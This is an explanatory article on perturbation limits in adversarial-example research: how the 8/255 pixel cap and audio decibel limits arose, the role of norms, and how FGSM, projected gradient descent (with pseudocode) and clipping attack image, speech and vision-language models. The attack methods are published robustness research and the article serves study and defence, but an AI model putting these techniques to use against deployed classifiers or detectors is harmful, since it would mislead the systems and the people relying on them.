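# The maximum pixel change and the decibel limit in adversarial examples for images and audio

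## Images and sounds as numbers, and the small changes that mislead a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. A person sees the same object before and after the change, but an image classifier puts the altered copy in a different and often absurd category. An attacker can also add faint noise to a recording of one sentence so that a speech recognition program transcribes it as another.

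Experiments need a definition of "slightly", and two are common. For images, researchers usually require that no pixel value change by more than a fixed amount. For audio, they often require that the loudest point of the added sound be a set number of decibels (units on a logarithmic scale of loudness) below the loudest point of the recording. Both rules apply to the numbers in a file, although what matters in the end is what a person sees or hears.

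### Pixels and samples

A digital image is a grid of small squares called pixels, each stored as one or more whole numbers. A greyscale pixel has one number for brightness, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour pixel has three numbers on the same scale, for red, green and blue. The scale stops at 255 because the usual format uses eight bits (binary digits) for each number, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible values. Reading the pixels row by row turns the image into one long list of numbers. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of test images, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. Many papers divide these numbers by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. One step on the original scale is then 1/255, or about 0.004, which is why limits on pixel changes are often written as fractions like 8/255.

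A recording is also a list of numbers, called samples, which are measurements of the sound wave taken at regular intervals. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) worked with speech at 16,000 samples a second, so five seconds of speech is a list of 80,000 numbers. Each sample is a signed 16-bit number, meaning a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. Samples stay near zero in silence and swing far above and below it in loud sounds.

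Researchers call such inputs continuous, even though the files store whole numbers. In practice, this means that changing a number slightly has almost no effect on the image or sound. If a pixel value changes from 130 to 131, for example, the picture is the same for ordinary purposes. An attack program can therefore treat the values as decimals, work out whether to raise or lower each one, and round to whole numbers at the end. The steps between whole numbers do matter to one argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which starts from the idea that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the file to record.

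A word cannot be changed by a small amount, as a pixel value can be when it goes from 130 to 131. Changing one letter of "cat" gives "cut" or "car", which mean something else. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, identifies two difficulties: it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and the calculus that guides attacks on images does not apply to text, which can change only in discrete steps. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so an attacker might try changing those slightly. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, object that this does not solve the problem, because it assumes that a reader will not notice when every word is replaced by a nearby one. According to *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), swapping single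 letters or words often leaves misspellings and bad grammar that readers can spot.

### Models, losses and gradients

A model here is a function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. It takes the list of input numbers and returns a list of scores. An image classifier returns one score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. DeepSpeech, the speech transcription system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, instead returns a probability for every letter fifty times a second, and a further step turns those probabilities into text.

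Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the model's scores favour a wrong answer and small when they favour the right one. The loss gradient used in attacks has one entry for each pixel value or audio sample in the input. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value changes.

Suppose an image had only three pixel values and the gradient of the loss was (0.5, −2, 0). Raising the first value by one unit would raise the loss by about 0.5, raising the second would lower it by about 2, and raising the third would make no difference. An attacker who wants a larger loss therefore raises the first value by one and lowers the second by one, which raises the loss by about 2.5. These figures are approximate because the gradient changes as the pixel values change, so many attacks take a series of small steps and recompute the gradient after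 each.

The change to the input is called the perturbation, written δ. It is a list of the same length as the input x, and the adversarial example is the sum x + δ. In an untargeted attack, any wrong output counts as success, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct answer. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong output chosen beforehand, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat, so the attacker lowers the loss for "dog". Only targeted attacks are of much interest for speech because, as Carlini and Wagner remark, an attacker gains little by getting a program to transcribe "test sentence" as "test sentense".

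Computing a gradient exactly requires the model's parameters. Most work on these limits assumes that the attacker can read them, an assumption known as white-box access. This deliberately favours the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, borrow from cryptography the principle that a defence should hold up even when its whole design is public. Keeping the parameters secret also protects a model less than one might expect. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, note that an attacker who can only send queries to a model can train a substitute, attack it, and use the result against the original.

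### Four ways to measure a perturbation

A perturbation may contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, but limiting its size requires a single number. A norm is a rule for reducing the list to that number. Four norms recur in this literature, and their results differ more than a newcomer might guess. As a short example, the perturbation δ = (3, −1, 0, 2) raises the first value by 3, lowers the second by 1, leaves the third unchanged and raises the fourth by 2.

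| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | How many values changed | Count the entries other than 0 | 3 |
| 1-norm | The total change, ignoring signs | 3 + 1 + 0 + 2 | 6 |
| 2-norm | Ordinary straight-line distance | √(9 + 1 + 0 + 4) = √14 | about 3.74 |
| Infinity norm | The largest single change | Largest of 3, 1, 0 and 2 | 3 |

The 1-norm and 2-norm come from one formula, ‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p set to 1 or 2. As p approaches infinity, the result approaches the size of the largest change, which is therefore called the infinity-norm. The 0-norm, which counts the changed entries, is not a true norm because doubling every change doesn't double the count. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels, so a pixel counts once whether one, two or three of its colour values change.

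The change (2, 2, 2, 2) has a 0-norm of 4, a 1-norm of 8, a 2-norm of 4 and an infinity norm of 2. It is a smaller change than (3, −1, 0, 2) by the infinity norm but a larger one by the other three. A cap on the infinity norm lets an attacker alter every value in the file, provided that each alteration is small, while a cap on the 0-norm allows large changes to a few pixels. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, associate the 2-norm and the infinity norm with a slight blurring of the whole image, and the 1-norm with scattered specks like salt and pepper.

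The pixel limit and the decibel limit both cap the infinity norm, because Carlini and Wagner adopted the convention from image research. The decibel limit expresses this cap on a logarithmic scale.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the first adversarial examples for deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by the 2-norm, that would produce that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weight to search for the closest image that worked. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled all the published examples, which were picked at random, as "ostrich". They measured distortion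 as the 2-norm of the perturbation divided by the square root of the number of values, which is roughly the typical change to one value. The average distortion on 64 images for AlexNet was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

Whether a perturbation misleads a model depends on the combination of directions in which the values move, not just on its size. On one small network for MNIST digits, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 caused an error on every image, while larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused none. Perturbations made for one network can also mislead another with different parameters. Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations made for one digit network to size 0.1 and fed the images to a second network, which had been trained on entirely separate digits. The second network got 43% of them wrong, compared with 2.7% for images with random noise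 of the same size.

Biggio's group arrived at much the same method as Szegedy's while trying to evade detectors. Researchers had known since 2004 that a few well-chosen word changes could get an email past a spam filter. Szegedy's group wanted to see what networks had learned, and expected the search to return visible changes to the object or its background. Biggio and Roli describe the gradient attacks of 2013 as a parallel discovery from these two starting points. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, opens with a demonstration that tries to make a simple classifier take a handwritten 3 for a 7. The attack limited the 1-norm of the change, so the changes to all 784 pixels could add up to at most 5,000 grey levels, or a little over six per pixel if spread evenly. It succeeded even though the altered digit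 only weakly resembled a 7.

The main experiment by Biggio and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious PDF files, whose input was a count of keywords in the file. Deleting content could break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, and the 1-norm was the number added. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade the linear version of the detector. Biggio and colleagues held that a distance should reflect the effort of making a change. In the work on images, it soon came to represent how much of the change a person would perceive.

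### Why there has to be a limit, and what it stands in for

Without a limit on changes, an attacker who wants the output "dog" could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the model's answer would be correct. Carlini and colleagues give essentially this reason for restricting the attacker: a large enough change alters what the image shows. Under the usual definition, a misclassified input counts as an adversarial example only if its distance from the original is at most some small number ε. They state the assumption behind this definition, which is that changes this small do not alter the input's true category.

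Papers often conflate two requirements for a "small" change, that it leaves the input in the same category and that people can't perceive it. Szegedy and colleagues mention both within a few lines, writing that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category" and calling their perturbations imperceptible.

An altered image can meet two different standards. One is that a viewer cannot tell it from the original when the two are side by side. The other is that the viewer still names the same thing, such as a cat, even if speckles or a strange tint are visible. For speech, the first standard is that a listener hears nothing added, and the second is that the listener still writes down the original sentence.

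Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call the two kinds of change indistinguishable and content-preserving. As an example of a content-preserving change, they describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright check. The pirate can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, and viewers will notice the change but tolerate it. They also looked for a real system where an attacker would strictly need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling case, though a subtler change often helps the attacker.

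Requiring that viewers not notice a change is stricter than requiring that they still give the image the same name. Viewers who cannot tell the copy from the original will presumably name both the same way, but they can also recognise the sitter in a portrait with an obvious pencilled moustache. Researchers can test whether a change is noticeable by showing people both versions and asking if they differ. To test whether it affects what people recognise, they need to show the altered version by itself and ask what it is. If viewers notice a perturbation every time, that disproves the claim that it is imperceptible, but not the claim that they would still call the image a cat.

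There is no formula for whether somebody will notice a change. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it depends on how long they have to look and whether they have any reason to look hard. People could judge the changes during the search, and *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports doing this with only a few rounds of judgement. That is hard to imagine for an attack like the one on DeepSpeech, which ran for up to 5,000 steps per recording. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) states that there is no efficient way to compute the true perceptual distance between two images. A norm is quick to compute, and two laboratories will get the same value. With a limit on the norm, an opponent can also refute a claim of robustness by producing one perturbation within the limit that works where the defender said none would.

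A norm can overstate or understate how visible a change is to a person. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images Gilmer and colleagues count this as a large perturbation under any of the usual norms. Two altered images can also be the same distance from an original while one looks nearly untouched and the other badly damaged. Carlini and Wagner conceded in 2016 that no distance metric matches human judgement perfectly, and left the search for a better one to others. Carlini and colleagues call norm limits a poor match for real threats, but defend their use because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. A model that withstands attacks within the limits may still fail against that attacker.

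## How the maximum pixel change became the standard limit

Szegedy's group had measured perturbations by the 2-norm. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues instead capped the largest change to any pixel. They based the cap on how cameras and image files record brightness, which justifies only a very small one. Researchers soon used much larger caps, for which they gave other reasons or none.

### The argument from precision

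An eight-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from darkest to brightest. If two versions of a scene differ by less than that at every pixel, the format can't record the difference, so a classifier should give both the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues state that if the categories are well separated, x and x + δ should get the same label whenever the infinity norm of δ is below ε, where ε is small enough that the sensor or storage format would discard the change.

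This reasoning leads to the infinity norm because precision applies to each stored value separately. In an image with a million values, changing every value by a third of a step gives a 2-norm of about 333 steps, while changing one value by ten steps gives a 2-norm of 10 steps. The first change is far larger in the 2-norm, even though the format can store only the second. In the infinity norm, the first change is smaller, at 1/3 of a step compared with 10.

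This argument doesn't depend on eyesight and would apply equally to thermometer readings that nobody looks at. It is also narrow, because rounding restores the original image exactly if an attacker adds less than half a step to each whole-number pixel value and saves the result as an ordinary eight-bit file. The smallest change that can remain in the saved file is one full step. Goodfellow and colleagues used a change of that size in their best-known example, in which the image classifier GoogLeNet labeled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon. They give ε as .007, which they describe as the size of the smallest bit of an eight-bit image after GoogLeNet has converted the pixels to its own scale.

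### Larger limits in the same paper

For the MNIST digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to .25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly 64 steps. They explain in a footnote that MNIST pixels can be grey, but nearly all of them represent either "ink" or "no ink". A blank pixel can rise from 0 to .25 at most, and a fully inked one can fall from 1 only to .75, so the two kinds stay well apart. They add that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

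The standard here is different: whether readers can still recognize the digit. An image file can record a change of 64 steps, and the change is easy to see when a blank background moves a quarter of the way towards full ink. Goodfellow and colleagues still mention "the precision of our features" when they discuss training with ε = .25, but precision there can only mean how much of a pixel's value matters for reading the digit.

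They also attacked a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with ε = .1. They give no reason for this number, and note only in a second footnote that preprocessing had left the pixel values with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of roughly 0.5.

The values .007, .25 and .1 are not directly comparable because each is on a different scale. One step is about .004 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. When they run from −1 to 1, as some networks require, the same step is about .008, which is close to the panda's .007. Counted in steps, the limit for digits was about 64 times the limit for the panda, although dividing .25 by .007 gives only about 36.

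The limit of .1 for CIFAR-10 is harder to convert to the original pixel scale. It equals a fifth of the standard deviation after preprocessing. If the preprocessing only rescaled the pixels, the equivalent limit would be a fifth of their original standard deviation. But some common methods also mix neighbouring pixels, and then no single limit on the original values corresponds to a limit on the processed ones.

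### The numbers after 2014

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed with a phone. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and kept pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale. Before printing, they tried limits on the pixel change from 2 to 128 on all 50,000 validation images. A simple one-step attack halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest limits. Accuracy then stayed about level up to 32 and fell almost to zero by 128, where the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well.

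For the rest of their experiments, the researchers kept ε to 16 or less because attacks within that range still caused many errors and people would see the changes as "a small noise (if perceived at all)". The second reason concerns eyesight, but it is the researchers' own impression of the images. A limit of 16 is sixteen times the single step in the panda example, so the argument from precision no longer applies.

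In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change to each image that would produce a chosen wrong label, rather than fixing a limit in advance. With randomly chosen target labels, the infinity norm of the changes they found averaged .16 on MNIST, .013 on CIFAR-10 and .006 on ImageNet, on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 41, 3 and 1.5 steps of 1/255. These figures suggest why the limit for digits has always been so much larger. Even with the easiest wrong label for each digit, the average was .13, or about 33 steps, so few attacks on MNIST would have succeeded within a limit of 8 steps.

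Changes this small can be lost when an image is stored and its pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects whether an attack succeeds at ε = .1, and that most earlier work had ignored it. Because their own changes were small enough for rounding to matter, they checked every result after rounding. They report that on ImageNet they could obtain any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change they call impossible to detect visually. An attack limited to one step could therefore already fool an undefended ImageNet classifier. Larger limits are more useful for testing defences, since it is harder for a network to withstand changes of 8 steps than changes of 1.

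Carlini and Wagner used three norms because most existing papers had used one of them, and they relied on earlier work suggesting that these norms reasonably approximate how different two images look to people. They also describe the ε in Goodfellow's attack as "sufficiently small so as to be undetectable". That description fits the panda but not the digits, since Goodfellow and colleagues had claimed only that people could still read the digits.

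The figure of 8 for CIFAR-10 appears in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They developed a strong form of adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images within a stated limit during training and the network learns from the altered copies. The method requires a set of allowed perturbations. Mądry and colleagues write that for images this set should capture "perceptual similarity", and they call the infinity-norm limit a natural choice, citing Goodfellow and colleagues. They leave more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research. They set ε to 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. They give no reason for either number where they introduce them.

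Elsewhere in the paper, Mądry and colleagues do argue for an upper bound on the limit. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. They point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart. At 0.3, a blank pixel can rise to 0.3 and an inked one can fall to 0.7, which leaves a gap of 0.4. The argument rules out limits above 0.5 but doesn't justify choosing 0.3 over 0.2 or 0.4.

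A later experiment suggests that 0.3 was near the highest limit this training could handle. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the MNIST network at every limit from 0.1 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1. Training failed at every value above 0.3. The paper's explanation is that such large distortions are "clearly perceptible", but this is weak, because a network may be able to learn to ignore a distortion that people can see. The grey-image argument better explains the failures above 0.5, but neither explanation accounts for the failure at 0.4.

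### How 8/255 and 4/255 became fixed

Mądry and colleagues released their code and invited other researchers to attack both networks. Anyone who did so, or who wanted to compare a new defence with theirs, had a practical reason to use the same limits. A network trained to resist changes up to one size may fail on slightly larger ones, and the accuracy of their MNIST network fell sharply just past 0.3. Testing it at 0.4 would therefore have revealed little about the training method, and a rival defence would have had an unfair advantage if it were tested only at 0.2.

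Researchers applied multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet later because it takes so much computation. Each step of the attack requires another full backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack multiplies the computation needed for training by roughly ten. According to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), nobody had scaled the multi-step method to ImageNet before that work, which spread the training over 53 machines.

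*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made the limits part of the rules of a public leaderboard. It ranked models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when each is attacked within a stated limit, and collected more than 120 evaluations. For the infinity norm, it set the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Using the same limits for every model makes the ranking possible, and it also gives anyone who wants a place on the leaderboard a reason to train at those limits.

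Croce and colleagues explain that these thresholds are "established in the literature" and that earlier researchers chose them so that an image's true label should stay the same. This is the standard of recognition, and Mądry and colleagues had not claimed as much when they set the value of 8. In the same section, Croce and colleagues contrast norm-limited perturbations with common image corruptions, which they say are "not imperceptible", and so imply that norm-limited perturbations are imperceptible. They cite no test with viewers there for either recognition or imperceptibility.

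Croce and colleagues also do not explain there why ImageNet gets half the limit of CIFAR-10. The smallest changes that Carlini and Wagner found were also about half as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so a lower limit may have kept the task feasible for the available defences. This is a guess based on those numbers.

The table converts the fixed limits to steps on the 0 to 255 scale where that is possible.

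| Source | Images | ε as published | Pixel scale | Size in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | ImageNet panda | .007 | GoogLeNet's own | 1 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | MNIST | .25 | 0 to 1 | about 64 |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | .1 | preprocessed | not directly convertible |
| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet | up to 16 | 0 to 255 | up to 16 |
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 0 to 1 | about 77 |
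| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0 to 255 | 8 |
| Croce and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Croce and colleagues | ImageNet | 4/255 | 0 to 1 | 4 |

### A survey of the reasons

Many other papers also borrowed their measure from earlier work. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used norms of the pixel changes in their attacks. Half of the 27 used these norms because other papers had. A fifth assumed, without providing evidence, that the norms match human perception well. The rest gave no justification.

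Sen and colleagues report the survey in two sentences of their introduction. They do not list the 32 papers or explain how they chose and sorted them, so readers cannot check the count. The percentages must be rounded, since half of 27 is not a whole number. Still, the works above give both kinds of reason. Carlini and Wagner openly followed existing practice, and Mądry and colleagues wanted a set that captured perceptual similarity but offered no evidence that theirs did.

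The survey covers the choice of norm, which is separate from the choice of ε. A researcher might have good reasons to limit the largest change without having any for setting that limit at 8.

### Current values and claims of invisibility

Two recent papers apply the old limits to newer kinds of model, though two papers are too few to represent the whole field. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Their perturbations leave the answer unchanged but alter how confident the model appears to be in it, so that a system relying on that confidence accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. They tried limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 and based their main results on 8/255, which they list as the "standard" budget. This is the same limit that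 Mądry and colleagues had used for small photographs in ten categories, now applied to models with billions of parameters.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small but "make no claim of invisibility", and they say it is perceptible on close inspection in a minority of images. They measured it with LPIPS, which uses the internal features of a neural network to measure the difference between two images. The attacked images averaged 0.067, so by this measure the attack changed the images about as much as trimming two pixels from the originals and resizing them (0.074), and much more than lightly compressing them (0.006).

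*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) goes higher, with limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The largest lets each value change by about an eighth of its full range. *RAID* is a collection of 216,000 adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. It is meant to test attacks on detectors that the attacker has never seen, and a larger limit makes those attacks stronger.

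Eddoubi and colleagues write that capping the largest change does not by itself show how much a perturbation distorts an image. They measured the distortion with LPIPS, which averaged 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. They decline to call any of their perturbations imperceptible, and add that even a low score on such a measure would not prove that people cannot see the change. Yet their abstract mentions "imperceptible perturbations" as a way for attackers to evade detection.

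## Why the pixel limit is easy to compute with

Many papers adopted the pixel limit because earlier papers had, but it is also easy to compute with. It restricts each pixel value separately, so an attacker can change every value by the maximum amount. Under a limit on the 2-norm or the 1-norm, a large change to one value leaves less room to change the others. Most of the shortcuts that attackers and defenders use rely on being able to treat each value separately.

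### The worst change to a weighted sum

The simplest useful model multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a score. For an input x and weights w, the score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score as much as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term contains only one entry of δ, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The best choice is δᵢ = ε if wᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε if it is negative. Either way, the term adds ε|wᵢ|. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = ε·sign(w), where "sign" turns each weight into 1, −1 or 0. It raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε‖w‖₁.

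With w = (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which gives the largest possible gain, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.35. The third value moves as far as the first even though it contributes only a quarter as much, because under this limit changing one value doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

The best perturbation is also simple to compute under the other norms. Under a 2-norm cap of 0.1, it is proportional to the weights, and the gain is 0.1 × √5.25, or about 0.23. Under a 1-norm cap of 0.1, it puts the entire change on the first value, for a gain of 0.2. So for a single weighted sum, the pixel limit isn't much easier to use than the other two. It has advantages when an attack takes several steps or when someone wants a proof.

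### Why more pixels help the attacker

Goodfellow and colleagues write the gain as εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. Suppose m = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. For an MNIST digit, with 784 values, the gain is about 0.8. For a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, with 268,203 values, it is about 268. The largest change to any value is 0.1 in both cases, but the photograph has many more values, so the small changes add up to a much larger change in the score.

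This comparison assumes that the average weight stays the same as the image grows. If the weights shrank in proportion to 1/√n, the gain would grow only with √n. The photograph's gain would then be about 18 times the digit's, instead of 342 times.

Random noise of the same size has much less effect because the changes it causes mostly cancel out. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. With the three weights above, the eight equally likely results are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and their negatives, which average zero. With n weights of equal size m, the typical change is about εm√n, compared with εmn for the worst perturbation. The worst perturbation is about 28 times as effective as noise for the digit and over 500 times for the photograph. This helps explain why Szegedy and colleagues could mislead a digit network on every image with small perturbations, even though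 larger random noise caused no errors.

Training on random noise also protects a network far less than training on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested both on images of digits, using maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums. An ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Networks trained with noise did about as badly. The error rate was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel by exactly ε in a random direction, and 90.4% when the size of the movement was random too. Training on adversarial digits cut the error rate to 17.9%.

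### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network's loss is not a weighted sum of the pixel values, but for small changes it behaves roughly like one. If g is the loss gradient at the image x, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

The attacker can't change L(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible. This is the weighted-sum problem again, with g in place of w, and the answer is δ = ε·sign(g). Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. It takes only one backward pass through the network to compute g.

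Goodfellow and colleagues expected the approximation to hold well because designers make networks almost linear to make them easier to train. The common ReLU (rectified linear unit), for instance, computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

In 2014 tests on MNIST with ε = .25, the method produced an error rate of 99.9% on a softmax classifier, which computes one weighted sum for each digit, and 89.4% on the maxout network. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. Neither network had any defence.

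For a model with a single weighted sum, the method is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the limit can lower the score for the correct class further. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack reduces the model's margin on every image by the same amount, ε‖w‖₁. To train against the worst case, the program can subtract that amount before it computes the loss, without running any attacks, but there is no such formula for deep networks.

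A single step is much less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner tested a single-step attack with randomly chosen target labels, using whatever ε worked best for each image. It succeeded on 42% of MNIST digits, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. When they took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each, the success rates were 100%, 100% and 99%. A single step is also not enough to make a speech recognition program output a chosen sentence.

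### Clipping and projected gradient descent

After several steps, a perturbation may exceed the limit. The attack must then project it, which means moving it to the nearest perturbation that obeys the limit. The images within ε of an original form a box because each value has its own minimum and maximum. This box is a square for two pixel values and a cube for three. The valid images, whose values all lie between 0 and 255, also form a box. The two boxes overlap in a third box, where each value lies between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(255, xᵢ + ε), with xᵢ being the original value.

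With ε = 8, a pixel value of 130 may end up anywhere from 122 to 138, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. If a step takes the first to 141 and the second to −4, projection puts them back to 138 and 0. Programmers call this clipping. Kurakin and colleagues wrote it as one formula that enforces both limits, where x is an original pixel value and x′ the proposed new one:

min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

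Clipping each pixel value to its permitted range gives exactly the nearest permitted image. The squared distance between two images is a sum with one term for each pixel value, and clipping makes every term as small as that range allows.

Projected gradient descent alternates between gradient steps and clipping. Despite the name, the untargeted version uses gradient ascent because the attacker wants a higher loss. In the pseudocode below, x is the original image, α is the step size and T is the number of steps.

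```
low  = max(0, x − ε)
high = min(255, x + ε)
z = a random image between low and high
repeat T times:
    g = gradient of the loss at z
    z = clip(z + α · sign(g), low, high)
return z
```

Kurakin and colleagues used this loop but started from the original image. They set α to 1 and took 1.25ε steps for limits up to 16, so a limit of 8 meant ten steps, which is enough for any pixel value to reach the edge of the box.

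The loop finds an image with a high loss, but not necessarily the highest in the box. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The attacks ended at points far apart, yet their final losses were all similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that such attacks could still miss isolated points with a much higher loss. Robust accuracy measured with this attack is therefore at least as high as the true value.

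Adversarial training runs the whole attack loop inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues describe it as choosing the network's parameters to minimise the highest loss within each image's box, averaged over the training images. The network keeps changing, so the training program has to attack every image repeatedly. One pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images with a ten-step attack requires 600,000 projections. Clipping does each projection with only two comparisons per pixel value, which is negligible work compared with computing a gradient.

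Carlini and Wagner point out that clipping can cause trouble for optimisers with momentum, which carry part of each step over into the next, because it moves the image unexpectedly between steps. They instead wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and let the optimiser adjust v freely. Like clipping, this substitution relies on each value having its own separate range.

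### Projection under other distances

The table shows what projection does to the earlier example perturbation, (3, −1, 0, 2), under different limits, ignoring the valid pixel range.

| Limit | Nearest permitted perturbation | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm at most 2 | (2, −1, 0, 2) | Clip each entry |
| 2-norm at most 1.87 | (1.5, −0.5, 0, 1) | Multiply every entry by the same number |
| 1-norm at most 3 | (2, 0, 0, 1) | Move every entry towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero |

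Projection under the 2-norm is almost as easy as clipping, except when the result must also stay within the valid pixel range. Suppose an attack proposes the change (3, 4), the limit is 2.5, and the second pixel value can rise by only 1 before it reaches white. Rescaling gives (1.5, 2), and clipping then gives (1.5, 1). This change satisfies both constraints, but its 2-norm is only about 1.8. The nearest permitted change to the original proposal is about (2.29, 1), and finding it requires a search for the right scaling factor while clipping. Under the pixel limit, the changes that satisfy both constraints form a box, so clipping each value finds the nearest one without a search.

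The 1-norm needs a search even without the pixel range, because the program has to work out how far to move the entries towards zero (1 in the table). *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) adds a cap on each pixel value and the valid range to the 1-norm limit. Its program finds the distance by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and clips each entry to its own bounds.

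They also found that capping the pixel changes only after the attack had finished gave a success rate up to 88 percentage points lower than projecting at every step. Capping at the end removes part of the perturbation when no steps are left to make up for it elsewhere in the image.

The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, is much harder to compute with than the pixel limit. It treats brightness as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one image into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a small change by this measure because the brightness moves only one pixel.

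Measuring this distance requires solving an optimisation problem. The program must find the transport plan that moves brightness the least overall, where a plan states how much brightness goes from each pixel in one image to each pixel in the other. For a 784-pixel digit, a full plan has 784², or 614,656, entries. Projection is even harder because the program must find the nearest image that has a plan within the limit, which means adjusting the image and the plan together. Each step of the attack therefore includes its own optimisation, whereas the pixel limit needs only one clip.

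### Boxes and proofs of robustness

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every image in the box. It can't test them one by one because there are too many. With ε = 8, a pixel value away from the ends of the scale can take 17 whole-number values, so a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 such values has 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with more than 3,700 digits.

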